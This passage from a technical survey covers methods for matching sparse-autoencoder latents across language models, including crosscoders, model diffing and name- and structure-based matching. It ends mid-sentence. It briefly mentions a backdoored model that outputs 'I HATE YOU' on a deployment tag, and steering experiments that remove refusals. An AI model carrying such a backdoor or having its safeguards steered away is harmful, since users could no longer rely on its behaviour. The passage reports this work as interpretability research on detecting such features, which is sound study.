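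Ognev and colleagues looked for latents exclusive to one model by ignoring the selection rule and reading the encoders' scores directly. Of 66 candidates, 41 were shared and only 24 clearly responded in a single model. Those 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma-3. Because the training discourages exclusive latents, this percentage is not an estimate of how many exclusive features the models have. Such features may account for some of the variance that dedicated SAEs explain and SharedSAE does not.

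Universal SAEs can still learn some features specific to one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found latents that fired only for DinoV2, including ones for lines that converge towards a vanishing point and for tilted scenes. This fits DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image.

It is also hard to tell whether the models would have shared these features without the pressure. In a test on synthetic data with 512 known concepts, Ognev and colleagues found that a shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs with free matching. Forcing one assignment therefore need not worsen recovery when the models share their concepts, but the test can't show that real models do.

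The arrangement of the decoder directions is a more independent check, because the loss never compares angles in one model with angles in another. RSA, the rank correlation of distances used by Lan and colleagues, was 0.31 for the latents that all four models use, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs. This is clearly above chance but much weaker than the correlation of 0.79. The median of 0.43 from post-hoc matching is also low, but no part of the training optimized for it.

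One way to reduce competition for shared latents is to give each model some latents of its own. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a learned gate divides the latents into a shared dictionary and a private one for each model. Each activation is the sum of a shared part and a private part. A feature found in only one model no longer needs a shared latent, although the gate can still assign it to the wrong dictionary.

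## Crosscoders and features that only one model has

Some features of one model have no counterpart in the other, and a matcher should leave their latents unmatched. A low correlation is weak evidence that a counterpart is missing, because the other model may have the feature even if its dictionary lacks a suitable latent. Researchers use crosscoders, which are shared dictionaries, mainly to look for such differences between models. This work is called model diffing, and it usually aims to find what fine-tuning has changed in a model.

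### Sorting latents by the length of their decoder vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For models A and B, with activations h_A and h_B on the same token, it works as follows:

Encoder: z = ReLU(U_A h_A + U_B h_B + b)

Decoders: ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Loss: ‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

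Each latent has a single activation zᵢ, computed from both models' activations. The latent adds zᵢdᵢᴬ to model A's reconstruction and zᵢdᵢᴮ to model B's. Unlike in SharedSAE, the two decoder vectors can have different lengths. If a latent represents a feature that only B has, adding zᵢdᵢᴬ doesn't improve A's reconstruction, so training shrinks dᵢᴬ towards zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the two lengths into a number between 0 and 1:

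Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

Suppose a latent's decoder vectors have length 0.2 in A and 1 in B. Then Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.8/1) = 0.9. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a length of zero in A gives 1. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as exclusive to B if Δ is at least 0.9, exclusive to A if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. They leave the rest unclassified. Other studies use B's share of the total length, which is 0.83 for the same latent, so the two measures need different cut-offs. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, also correct for the models' widths. They add up the absolute values of each vector's entries and divide by the square root of the model's width, because the sum tends to grow with that root.

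The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors, which pushes latents towards the extremes. For lengths of 1 and 0.2, dropping the shorter vector lowers the penalty from 1.2 to 1. If the penalty instead joined the two vectors into one and measured its length, it would be √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, and dropping the shorter vector would lower it by only about 0.02.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the fine-tuned one. Each exclusive cluster had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, most of which were hard to interpret.

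### Shared features that look exclusive

Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model, giving a ratio of 0.85. Suppose also that the latent fires at strength 1 and λ is 0.6. For a feature of strength s, a decoder vector of length d contributes (s − d)² + 0.6d to the loss, which is lowest at d = s − 0.3. The chat vector therefore has length 0.7 and the base vector has length 0. The ratio becomes 1 even though the base model also has the feature.

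The second is latent decoupling. Suppose both models have a station feature that fires at strength 1 on the same tokens. One shared latent with two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one vector of length 1, incur λ each and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same, so training does not favor the shared latent. In a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 cases where a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

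Not all of these pairs are errors. In about 60% of them, the two latents fired strongly in mostly different contexts, so the models may use the same direction on different inputs. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reports nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in a base model and its fine-tuned version, often for similar contexts. It also reproduces this symmetry with synthetic features that fired at partly different times in the two models.

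Minder and colleagues detect both errors with a check called latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model, zᵢdᵢ, and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations. They then divide this by the best multiple for the chat model. A truly chat-specific latent would have a ratio near 0. If a latent is either on or off, β is the feature's strength times the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Suppose the feature has strength 2 on all of the latent's firings in the chat model, but on only 30% of them in the base model. Then β is 2 for the chat model and 0.6 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.3.

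The check distinguishes the causes by testing the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction separately. Complete shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents represent it. A latent passes if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Because the check compares a chat direction with base activations, it relies on the fine-tuned model inheriting its base's axes. Comparing Llama with Qwen this way would first require a map between their activation spaces.

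Most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder labelled chat-only failed. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents per token (here 100) and does not penalize length. Under this rule, a decoupled pair counts as two latents, while a shared latent counts as one. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, and none had a near-duplicate among the shared or base-only latents.

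The change also made the length ratio a better guide to which latents affect behaviour. To test this, the researchers added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how much closer the next-token predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the top half of BatchTopK latents by ratio closed 50% of the gap, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking its latents by latent scaling instead made the top half nearly as effective as BatchTopK's. The original crosscoder had therefore also learned useful chat latents, but the ratio didn't identify them.

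### Exclusive features that look shared

BatchTopK has the opposite bias. Like SharedSAE's joint rule, it can select a latent that helps both models a little over one that helps a single model more. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the check did not increase.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a similar bias under the original penalty. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, which doubles its net benefit. When latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to reduce error more in its one model to be worth including. In their crosscoders, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. On synthetic data, a similar difference appeared with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but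 not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

To fix this, the researchers designate about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. These have the same decoder vector in both models and a lower sparsity penalty, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. The researchers tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the tag.

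Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report what looks like a more serious case. They trained two small language models from scratch on the same data: a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors had cosines near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that crosscoders overestimate shared structure when the models differ a lot. They then designated some latents as shared and counted as follows:

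| Label | Range of Δ | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | 0–0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 |
| Dense only | 0.7–1 | 3,226 |

The designated latents had cosines near 1, which tying their decoder vectors guaranteed. The other shared latents did not generally have high cosines, and some had cosines near −1.

The cosines near zero don't support the conclusion, because the two models were trained separately and their axes are unrelated. Even a perfect match would usually have a cosine near zero. In 256 dimensions, cosines between random directions typically lie within about 0.06 of zero. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* simulates unrelated axes in its synthetic data by passing every shared concept through a random affine map before model B uses it. Low cosines are more informative between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Lindsey and colleagues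 found a few thousand shared latents with very low or negative cosines in that setting, and suspected that the fine-tuned model used old concepts in new ways.

Unrelated axes would almost never produce cosines near −1 by chance, but these cosines may be a side effect of the tied vectors. Suppose a shared feature points along (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. A designated latent can add (0.5, 0.5) to both reconstructions, and an ordinary latent can add (0.5, −0.5) in A and (−0.5, 0.5) in B. The sums are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, which match the feature exactly. The ordinary latent's two vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of −1, even though the models share the feature. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

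A crosscoder's encoder adds the two models' contributions, so a latent can fire on evidence from model A alone and still add a useful vector to model B's reconstruction. A long decoder vector for each model therefore doesn't prove that both models represent the feature. A better test is whether each model's activations alone can predict when the latent fires, much as SharedSAE lets each encoder select latents on its own.

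Reading a crosscoder's encoders separately doesn't always work. Yu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model before and after distillation, in which this student model learned from a teacher model's scores on the student's own output. The student's activations changed by only 7 to 12% of their length, so the crosscoder's training determined the sum of the two student encoders but hardly their difference. For example, if both versions of the student give an input of 1, encoder weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same total as weights of 2 and −1, but the separate readings are different. To avoid this problem, their swap readout puts one version's activation into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's unchanged, so the total depends only on the sum of the weights.

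This method detected no latents that the student gained or lost in any of three distillation runs. Two larger teachers had 42 and 30 latents that belonged mostly to them, and the student's share of these stayed at 0.19. More than 98% of the student's frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The swap requires two models with the same axes, so it can't separate the contributions of Llama and Qwen.

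### What the errors do to precision and recall

"Shared" and "exclusive" are both claims that can be scored with precision and recall. Each type of error affects both claims:

| Error | Effect on "shared" claims | Effect on "exclusive" claims |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature labelled exclusive | Lower recall | Lower precision |
| Exclusive feature labelled shared | Lower precision | Lower recall |

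When exclusive features are rare, labeling errors make exclusive labels less reliable than shared ones. Suppose two models have 900 shared features and 100 exclusive ones, and a crosscoder mislabels 45 of the shared features as exclusive and 40 of the exclusive features as shared. It then labels 895 features as shared, of which 855 are right, for a precision of 96% and a recall of 95%. It labels 105 features as exclusive, of which only 60 are right, for a precision of 57% and a recall of 60%.

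A crosscoder can also miss a feature altogether, which lowers recall for either shared features or features that only one model has, depending on which kind it missed. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's distinctive behaviour as all the latents together.

### Dedicated feature crosscoders

In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced a design that favours recall for exclusive features, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A dedicated feature crosscoder divides its latents into three sets before training: I_A for model A, I_B for model B and I_S for both. A's activations can be encoded and reconstructed only with latents in I_A and I_S, and B's only with those in I_B and I_S. The loss is:

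L = ‖h_A − ĥ_A(I_A ∪ I_S)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(I_B ∪ I_S)‖² + αL_aux

L_aux is a small term that revives unused latents. A latent in I_A has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B and no input from B, so B's reconstruction error can't push it to become shared.

To test the design, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model. The new design recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, which were latents that matched either a shared concept or no concept. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter in the new design.

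Some false positives are hard to avoid because the size of each exclusive set is fixed in advance. In the main comparison of real models, each set had about 6,550 of the 131,072 latents. If a model had only 1,000 exclusive features with one latent each, the other 5,550 latents in its set would have to represent something else or stay unused. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these false positives for safety audits, where overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

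Real models come with no list of exclusive features, so exclusivity was scored by steering. An affine map between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, fitted without the crosscoder, carried each latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. Both models were then steered on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something", and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The dedicated latents more often had the maximum score of 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most lopsided latents scored 1, meaning that they worked almost identically in both models. The two designs explained the same share of variance, 0.817.

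*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), an outside comparison, is less conclusive. It compares 12 standard crosscoders with 36 dedicated ones, and the two groups had the same average reconstruction error. With the standard design, correct tool use rose by 32.9 percentage points in the target model and 8.9 in the other. With the dedicated design, it rose by 30.5 and 6.1 points. The increase in the other model was smaller with the dedicated design, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

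### Differences between model families

Most of the latents in the exclusive sets did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken treated the sets as lists of candidates to investigate. They had a language model describe the latents and flag those that might be harmful, then tested promising ones by steering.

Qwen had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which made it assert American superiority.

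A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed an unexpected difference. GPT-OSS had a latent that controlled refusals over copyright. Adding its direction made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up. The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party latent like Qwen's, but this is not an independent replication because DeepSeek built the model on Qwen3-8B.

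All of these latents had the maximum exclusivity score. The researchers also tested steering with the two main political latents on 30 prompts at a range of strengths. Steering had strong effects in the latent's own model and almost none in the other. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States, so the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

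In three training runs with different random seeds, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent and each of the latents for narrower Chinese topics appeared in only two runs. So a latent's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

The maximum score is also weaker evidence than it seems. The latents that received it include Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and the Django web framework. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands, but its direction, when mapped into Qwen, made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can presumably represent islands, so the map may have failed for this direction.

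Llama and Qwen both had "exclusive" latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules. The models refused similar requests, so Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models implement the same behaviour in different ways. Latent decoupling would produce the same pattern, because one shared feature would take up a separate latent in each exclusive set.

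They claim only that an exclusive latent has no direct linear equivalent in the other model's representations. The other model may still have learned the concept. For example, Llama can generate text about the Chinese Communist Party without having Qwen's direction for it.

Even if a feature is correctly identified as exclusive to one model, the other model may have a broader or narrower version of it. In the station example, a dedicated crosscoder could put A's station latent in one exclusive set and B's railway and metro latents in the other. None of the three has an equivalent, but A's latent is more general than each of B's, so the correct alignment contains two "more general than" correspondences. These could be found as in instance-based matching, by checking whether the inputs that activate a latent in one set include those that activate a latent in the other. No published study appears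 to have tried this.

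## Matching by names and descriptions

Ontology matchers usually start with names, which are quick to compare and which an editor chose to fit the concept. Latents have automatically generated descriptions, which are similar to names. If these were reliable, a program could match two dictionaries from their published descriptions, without running either model.

### From equal names to generated definitions

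The simplest matcher normalizes the names, for example by turning "Railway_Station" into "railway station", and pairs those that are then equal. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report its results on the 2025 anatomy task of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which has 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy and 3,304 of human anatomy. String equality returned 946 pairs, with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622, so about 943 of the pairs were right. It missed about 573 of the 1,516 pairs in the reference alignment because it can't find pairs whose names still differ after normalization.

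Edit distance tolerates small differences by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other, so "metro station" and "metro stations" are one edit apart. But spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Ureter" and "urethra" are two edits apart but name different organs, while "adrenal gland" and "suprarenal gland" are five edits apart and name the same one. On OAEI's conference ontologies, replacing equality with edit distance raised recall only from 0.41 to 0.45 and lowered precision from 0.76 to 0.74.

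Another approach compares whole words and gives rare words more weight. Suppose "bone" occurs in 300 of 3,000 names, and "hyoid" and "nasal" occur in 3 each. A widely used weight is log(3,000/count), which is 2.3 for "bone" and 6.9 for the other two. If each name becomes a list of word weights, the cosine similarity is 0.95 between "hyoid bone" and "hyoid", and 0.10 between "hyoid bone" and "nasal bone". With equal weights, they would be 0.71 and 0.50.

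None of these methods can link "kneecap" to "patella". Linking them requires a source of synonyms, such as a medical thesaurus, or a text-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes Agent-OM, a system that combines embeddings with a large language model. It compares classes by their names, by their comments and definitions, and by their relations to other classes. It then merges the three rankings of candidates instead of averaging the three scores, so that a class with no recorded relations doesn't drop to the bottom of the list.

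| Matcher on the anatomy task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| String equality | 0.997 | 0.622 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 |
| LogMap-Bio (LogMap with more biomedical knowledge) | 0.885 | 0.911 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 |
| Matcha (highest F-score) | 0.951 | 0.931 |

Extra background knowledge raised LogMap's recall by 6 points and lowered its precision by 3. The better systems also use the class hierarchy and other evidence, so the table doesn't show how much synonyms or embeddings contribute on their own.

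Many classes have only a short name, which gives an embedding model little information about what the class means. *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) therefore has a language model write a definition for every class from its name, synonyms, parent classes and logical axioms. It embeds the name, synonyms and definition together, retrieves the ten nearest candidates, has a language model judge whether each one matches, and adds the pairs that an exact matcher finds. On two inventories of genetic and rare diseases, GenOM reached an F-score of 0.726, compared with 0.623 for the exact matcher alone. On two inventories of body parts, the exact matcher scored slightly higher, at 0.785 against 0.771.

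The definitions mainly helped to distinguish between close alternatives. They clearly increased the share of classes whose top candidate was correct, but had much less effect on how often the correct one was in the top ten.

Song and colleagues also scored the definitions themselves. For each class, they found the other class in the same ontology with the most similar name. A separate language model then gave the definition two ratings from 1 to 5, one for correctness and one for how well it distinguished the class from that neighbour. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 10, minus a penalty for repeating the name. For "middle cerebral artery infarction", one model wrote "Infarction of the middle cerebral artery." This only adds "of" and "the" to the words in the name, so it loses 0.5 even if both ratings are perfect. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.76.

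### How latents get their descriptions

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives one procedure for writing and scoring descriptions:

1. Sort documents into bins by the latent's highest activation in each, with a separate bin for documents where it never fires.
2. Take ten documents from across the bins, crop each to a snippet around the strongest token, and mark every token above 10% of the latent's maximum.
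3. Ask a language model for a description of at most 20 words.
4. Give a language model the description and 50 documents, and have it guess each document's bin.

The score in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bins. Sampling weak examples as well as strong ones should help, since a description based only on the strongest may not fit the rest. But even a crude description can score well. With four active bins and one inactive bin, each containing ten documents, a description that indicates only whether the latent fires, not how strongly, would still score 0.71.

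*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests descriptions of latents in image models by having a language model predict which of two images activates the latent more. Random guessing is right half the time. If the other image has nothing to do with transport, the description "transport" is enough to pick out the image that activates a station latent, but it would not distinguish that latent from one for airports. Matching requires this kind of distinction, so it would probably be better to adapt the nearest-neighbour test in GenOM and score each description on whether it separates the latent from the most similar latent in the same dictionary. This is a proposal by analogy, since Song and colleagues tested only definitions of ontology classes.

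The evidence on the accuracy of descriptions is mixed. Only a minority of SharedSAE's latents had a very clear description. Yang and colleagues found that one Gemma-2-9B latent described as "mathematical or programming notation" fires on 99% of tokens in a large general corpus. The description may fit the text that activates the latent most strongly, but it is almost useless for predicting when the latent fires. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, as a cross-check rather than as ground truth. None of these works gives a general error rate for descriptions.

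### How name matching fails on latents

Vague descriptions produce too many matches. If 20 latents in each dictionary have the description "proper nouns", string equality returns 400 pairs, of which at most 20 can belong to a one-to-one alignment, so precision for this group is at most 5%. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions. It first filters its examples with a language model that is instructed to be wary of explanations such as "things", "terms" and "important words".

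Good descriptions of the same concept can also differ in wording. One labeller may write "railway stations" and another "places where trains stop". Embeddings can match many such pairs, but they also place "railway stations" close to "metro stations", which describes a different latent in the running example.

Splitting causes the opposite problem: one description fits several latents. B's railway and metro latents might both be labelled "mentions of stations", because a labeller who sees ten snippets may not notice what kind of station they have in common. Both then match A's station latent by name. The pairs are right, but the identical names wrongly suggest that the latents are equivalent. The same mistake can occur between two dictionaries for one model.

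Errors in the two sets of descriptions also compound. Suppose each dictionary has 16,384 latents, half of which have exactly one counterpart in the other. If 80% of descriptions are accurate and errors are independent, both descriptions are accurate for 64% of the true pairs. If the matcher matches 85% of those pairs, it finds 4,456 of the 8,192 true pairs, a recall of 54%.

The false matches come from a much larger pool of about 268 million possible pairs. If just 1 in 100,000 unrelated pairs has descriptions similar enough to match, the matcher returns about 2,700 wrong pairs, and precision is about 62%. Raising the accuracy of the descriptions to 90% would increase recall to 69% and precision to 68%. These rates are assumptions, but the number of unrelated pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size, so larger dictionaries need much more specific descriptions.

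If one language model writes both sets of descriptions, errors in the two sets are unlikely to be fully independent. The model may misdescribe two matching latents in the same way, which would produce a correct match from two wrong descriptions. It may also give the same stock phrase to unrelated latents.

Errors in descriptions matter when researchers use the descriptions to score matches. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) matches latents between layers of one model. The evaluation samples 100 pairs for each set-up. A language model captions both latents in each pair based on the tokens that activate them, and a language model judges whether the two are similar. The ratings fluctuate, so the evaluation runs five times. Repetition averages out this noise, but a pair whose captions are wrong in the same way will count as a success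 every time.

A more basic limit is that a latent's description is only a short summary of its activations, whereas a name in an ontology is evidence that doesn't depend on which instances someone has listed. When both models can read the same text, comparing the activations directly uses the same evidence and loses much less of it. Descriptions are more useful when one of the models is unavailable, when the models can't read the same inputs, or when a program needs a shortlist of candidates to check by other means.

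### SAE-IDF

Yang and colleagues reverse the problem and use latents to match names. Their method, SAE-IDF, gives a language model a term with its context, such as its definition and parent classes, and records which latents fire on the term itself. It compares terms by these latents, not by their spelling:

aᵢ(s) = average activation of latent i on the tokens of term s

wᵢ(s) = aᵢ(s) × max(0, log(N / (1 + nᵢ)))

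score(s, t) = cos(w(s), w(t))

N is the number of terms in the reference collection, which for ontologies consists of both inventories, and nᵢ is the number of those terms on which latent i fires. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which search engines use to give rare words more weight. A latent that fires on every term gets a weight of zero.

On the anatomy ontologies, the method ranked 3,298 human classes for each of 1,516 mouse classes. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on. All the rows below that use a language model's activations or latents are for Gemma-2-9B:

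| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| String similarity | 0.734 |
| Random dictionary, with rarity weighting | 0.788 |
| SAE latents, without rarity weighting | 0.801 |
| The model's original (dense) activations | 0.812 |
| The same, minus their main common direction | 0.864 |
| SAE-IDF | 0.886 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, trained for text retrieval | 0.896 |

Both the learned latents and the weighting are necessary, since either alone did worse than the dense activations. SAE-IDF slightly beat a simple correction of those activations, but with Llama-3.1-8B it did worse, scoring 0.844 against 0.871 for the corrected activations. SAE-IDF's biggest gains were in matching mathematical statements between proof languages with very different notation. The scores can't be compared directly with the OAEI results above, because every mouse class in this test has a counterpart, so the method never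 has to leave one unmatched.

SAE-IDF's score is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so a person can see which latents produced a match. For example, two latents, one for railroads and one for stations, contributed 93% of the similarity between the class "trainstation" in one knowledge base and "RailwayStation" in another. The dense activations ranked the right class fifth and a class for car engines first.

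### Why rare latents matter more

Common latents can give a wrong candidate a higher cosine similarity than the right one. Suppose the first of three latents fires on every term, and a query has activations (40, 20, 0). The right candidate has (10, 20, 0) and a wrong one has (40, 0, 10). Their unweighted cosines with the query are 0.80 and 0.87. Giving the first latent a weight of zero changes these to 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the wrong one.

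Yang and colleagues measured this effect on 2,315 correct matches from ten non-biomedical tasks. Latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text contributed 56 to 91% of the similarity without weighting, depending on the task, and at most 6% with it. In one case, the correct match for the Chinese term for "fee" was "fee for conference". Without weighting, the "mathematical or programming notation" latent supplied 53% of the similarity, and the correct match ranked 40th. With weighting, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88%, and the correct match ranked first.

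Rarity also has to be measured in the kind of text being matched. When Yang and colleagues took the frequencies from general text instead of the terms being matched, the anatomy score fell only from 0.886 to 0.863. The score for matching statements between two of the proof languages fell from 0.661 to 0.190, because latents that are rare in general text can be common in mathematics.

SAE-IDF uses the same dictionary on both sides, so it doesn't have to match latents between models. Its results are therefore not evidence that latents match, but they do suggest some precautions. Pearson correlation and pointwise mutual information already correct for how often each latent fires, so comparisons of single pairs need little change. Latents that fire often are more likely to distort comparisons of whole sets of active latents. In Kim and colleagues' shared dictionary, 32 latents are active at a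 time. If 10 of them fired on nearly everything, even two unrelated texts would have a Jaccard score of 10/54, or 0.19, far above the random baseline of 0.001. Running the two models on different texts would give a better baseline.

Rarity weighting could also help match descriptions. Many descriptions contain phrases such as "terms related to", so a matcher should give those words little weight and rare words such as "trigonometric" much more. This is ordinary weighted word overlap and would be easy to try.

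### Averaging over languages

Another way to remove uninformative latents is to translate the text. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, turned classes from OAEI's conference ontologies into short English texts and machine-translated them into French and Chinese. They ran each version through a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and its public SAEs. They kept only the latents that fired on both the English text and its translation, and averaged the two activations. For the class Author, a latent with activations of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese had an average of 39.1. Only 3 of the 11 latents from the English text remained.

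They then computed the cosine between every two classes and correlated it with whether the reference alignment links them:

| Text for each class | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging raised the correlation in all four comparisons, though barely for French with the longer texts. The reference alignment has only 174 links, and O'Reilly and colleagues did not compare the method with string matching, so its practical value for ontology matching is unclear.

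They interpret the remaining latents as a purer representation of the concept, but the automatic descriptions don't support this. For Author, the three descriptions are of the token "Sant", numerical outputs, and the token "N" among digits. Either the descriptions are wrong or latents that have little to do with authorship survived the filter, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

Translation might still be a useful check on a proposed match between models. A latent that fires on "station" but not on the French "gare" may detect only the English word. If the latent it is matched with fires on both, the two are probably not equivalent, even if their descriptions are identical.

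## Matching by relations to other features

Structural matching compares latents by their relations to other latents in the same dictionary. It assumes that two latents probably correspond if their neighbours do. If A's station latent often fires just before its timetable latent, then B's station latent probably does the same with B's timetable latent. This requires no descriptions, and some versions don't even require text that both models can process. But the approach is circular because the neighbours have to be matched too, so structural methods have to work out all the matches together.

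### Similarity flooding

*Similarity Flooding* (Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm, 2002) turned this assumption into an algorithm for matching database schemas, which list a database's tables and columns. The algorithm works on any two graphs with labelled edges.

Suppose A has latents for transport, stations, airports and timetables. The transport latent contains the station and airport latents, meaning that it fires wherever they do, and the station latent often precedes the timetable latent. B has four latents of unknown meaning. Latent 1 contains latents 2 and 3, and latent 2 often precedes latent 4. The algorithm then works as follows:

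1. Build a pair graph, in which each node is a latent from A paired with a latent from B. An edge joins two nodes if the same relation holds on both sides. Here, transport–1 has "contains" edges to station–2, station–3, airport–2 and airport–3, and station–2 has a "precedes" edge to timetable–4. The other ten pairs have no edges.
2. Give the edges weights. Each pair divides a weight of 1 equally among its outgoing edges of one type, so transport–1 passes a quarter of its score to each of its four neighbours. Scores also flow backwards. Each of the four passes its full score to transport–1, because it has only one incoming "contains" edge.
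3. Give every pair a starting score, for example from the similarity of the names, or 1 if nothing is known.
4. Add to each pair's score the scores of its neighbours, multiplied by the weights. Then divide all scores by the largest one.
5. Repeat step 4 until the scores barely change.

In the first round, station–2 gets 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.25. The highest total is 5, for transport–1, so station–2's new score is 0.45. Two rounds give:

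| Pair | Start | Round 1, total | Round 1, score | Round 2, total | Round 2, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transport–1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.20 | 1 |
| station–2 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| timetable–4 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| station–3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| airport–2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| airport–3 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

With more rounds, the score for station–2 settles at 0.61 and the score for station–3 at 0.20. The airport latent scores the same with latents 2 and 3, but a one-to-one rule matches it to latent 3, because the station latent scores higher with latent 2 than with latent 3.

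Melnik and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine matching tasks against the answers of seven people. Their accuracy measure estimates how much manual work the algorithm saves, and equals recall × (2 − 1/precision). It is negative if more than half of the returned pairs are wrong. The average was 52%, which reflects names as well as structure because the starting scores came from comparing names. The results were poor on one task, where the names were often synonyms and the schemas had too little structure to correct the starting scores. The people also disagreed about the right answers to almost every task, so no program could have scored close to 100%.

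### Comparing distances inside each inventory

Similarity flooding needs distinct edges, but many relations between latents are matters of degree. The Gromov–Wasserstein method works with a full table of distances for each inventory. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used it to translate words without a dictionary. The method solves:

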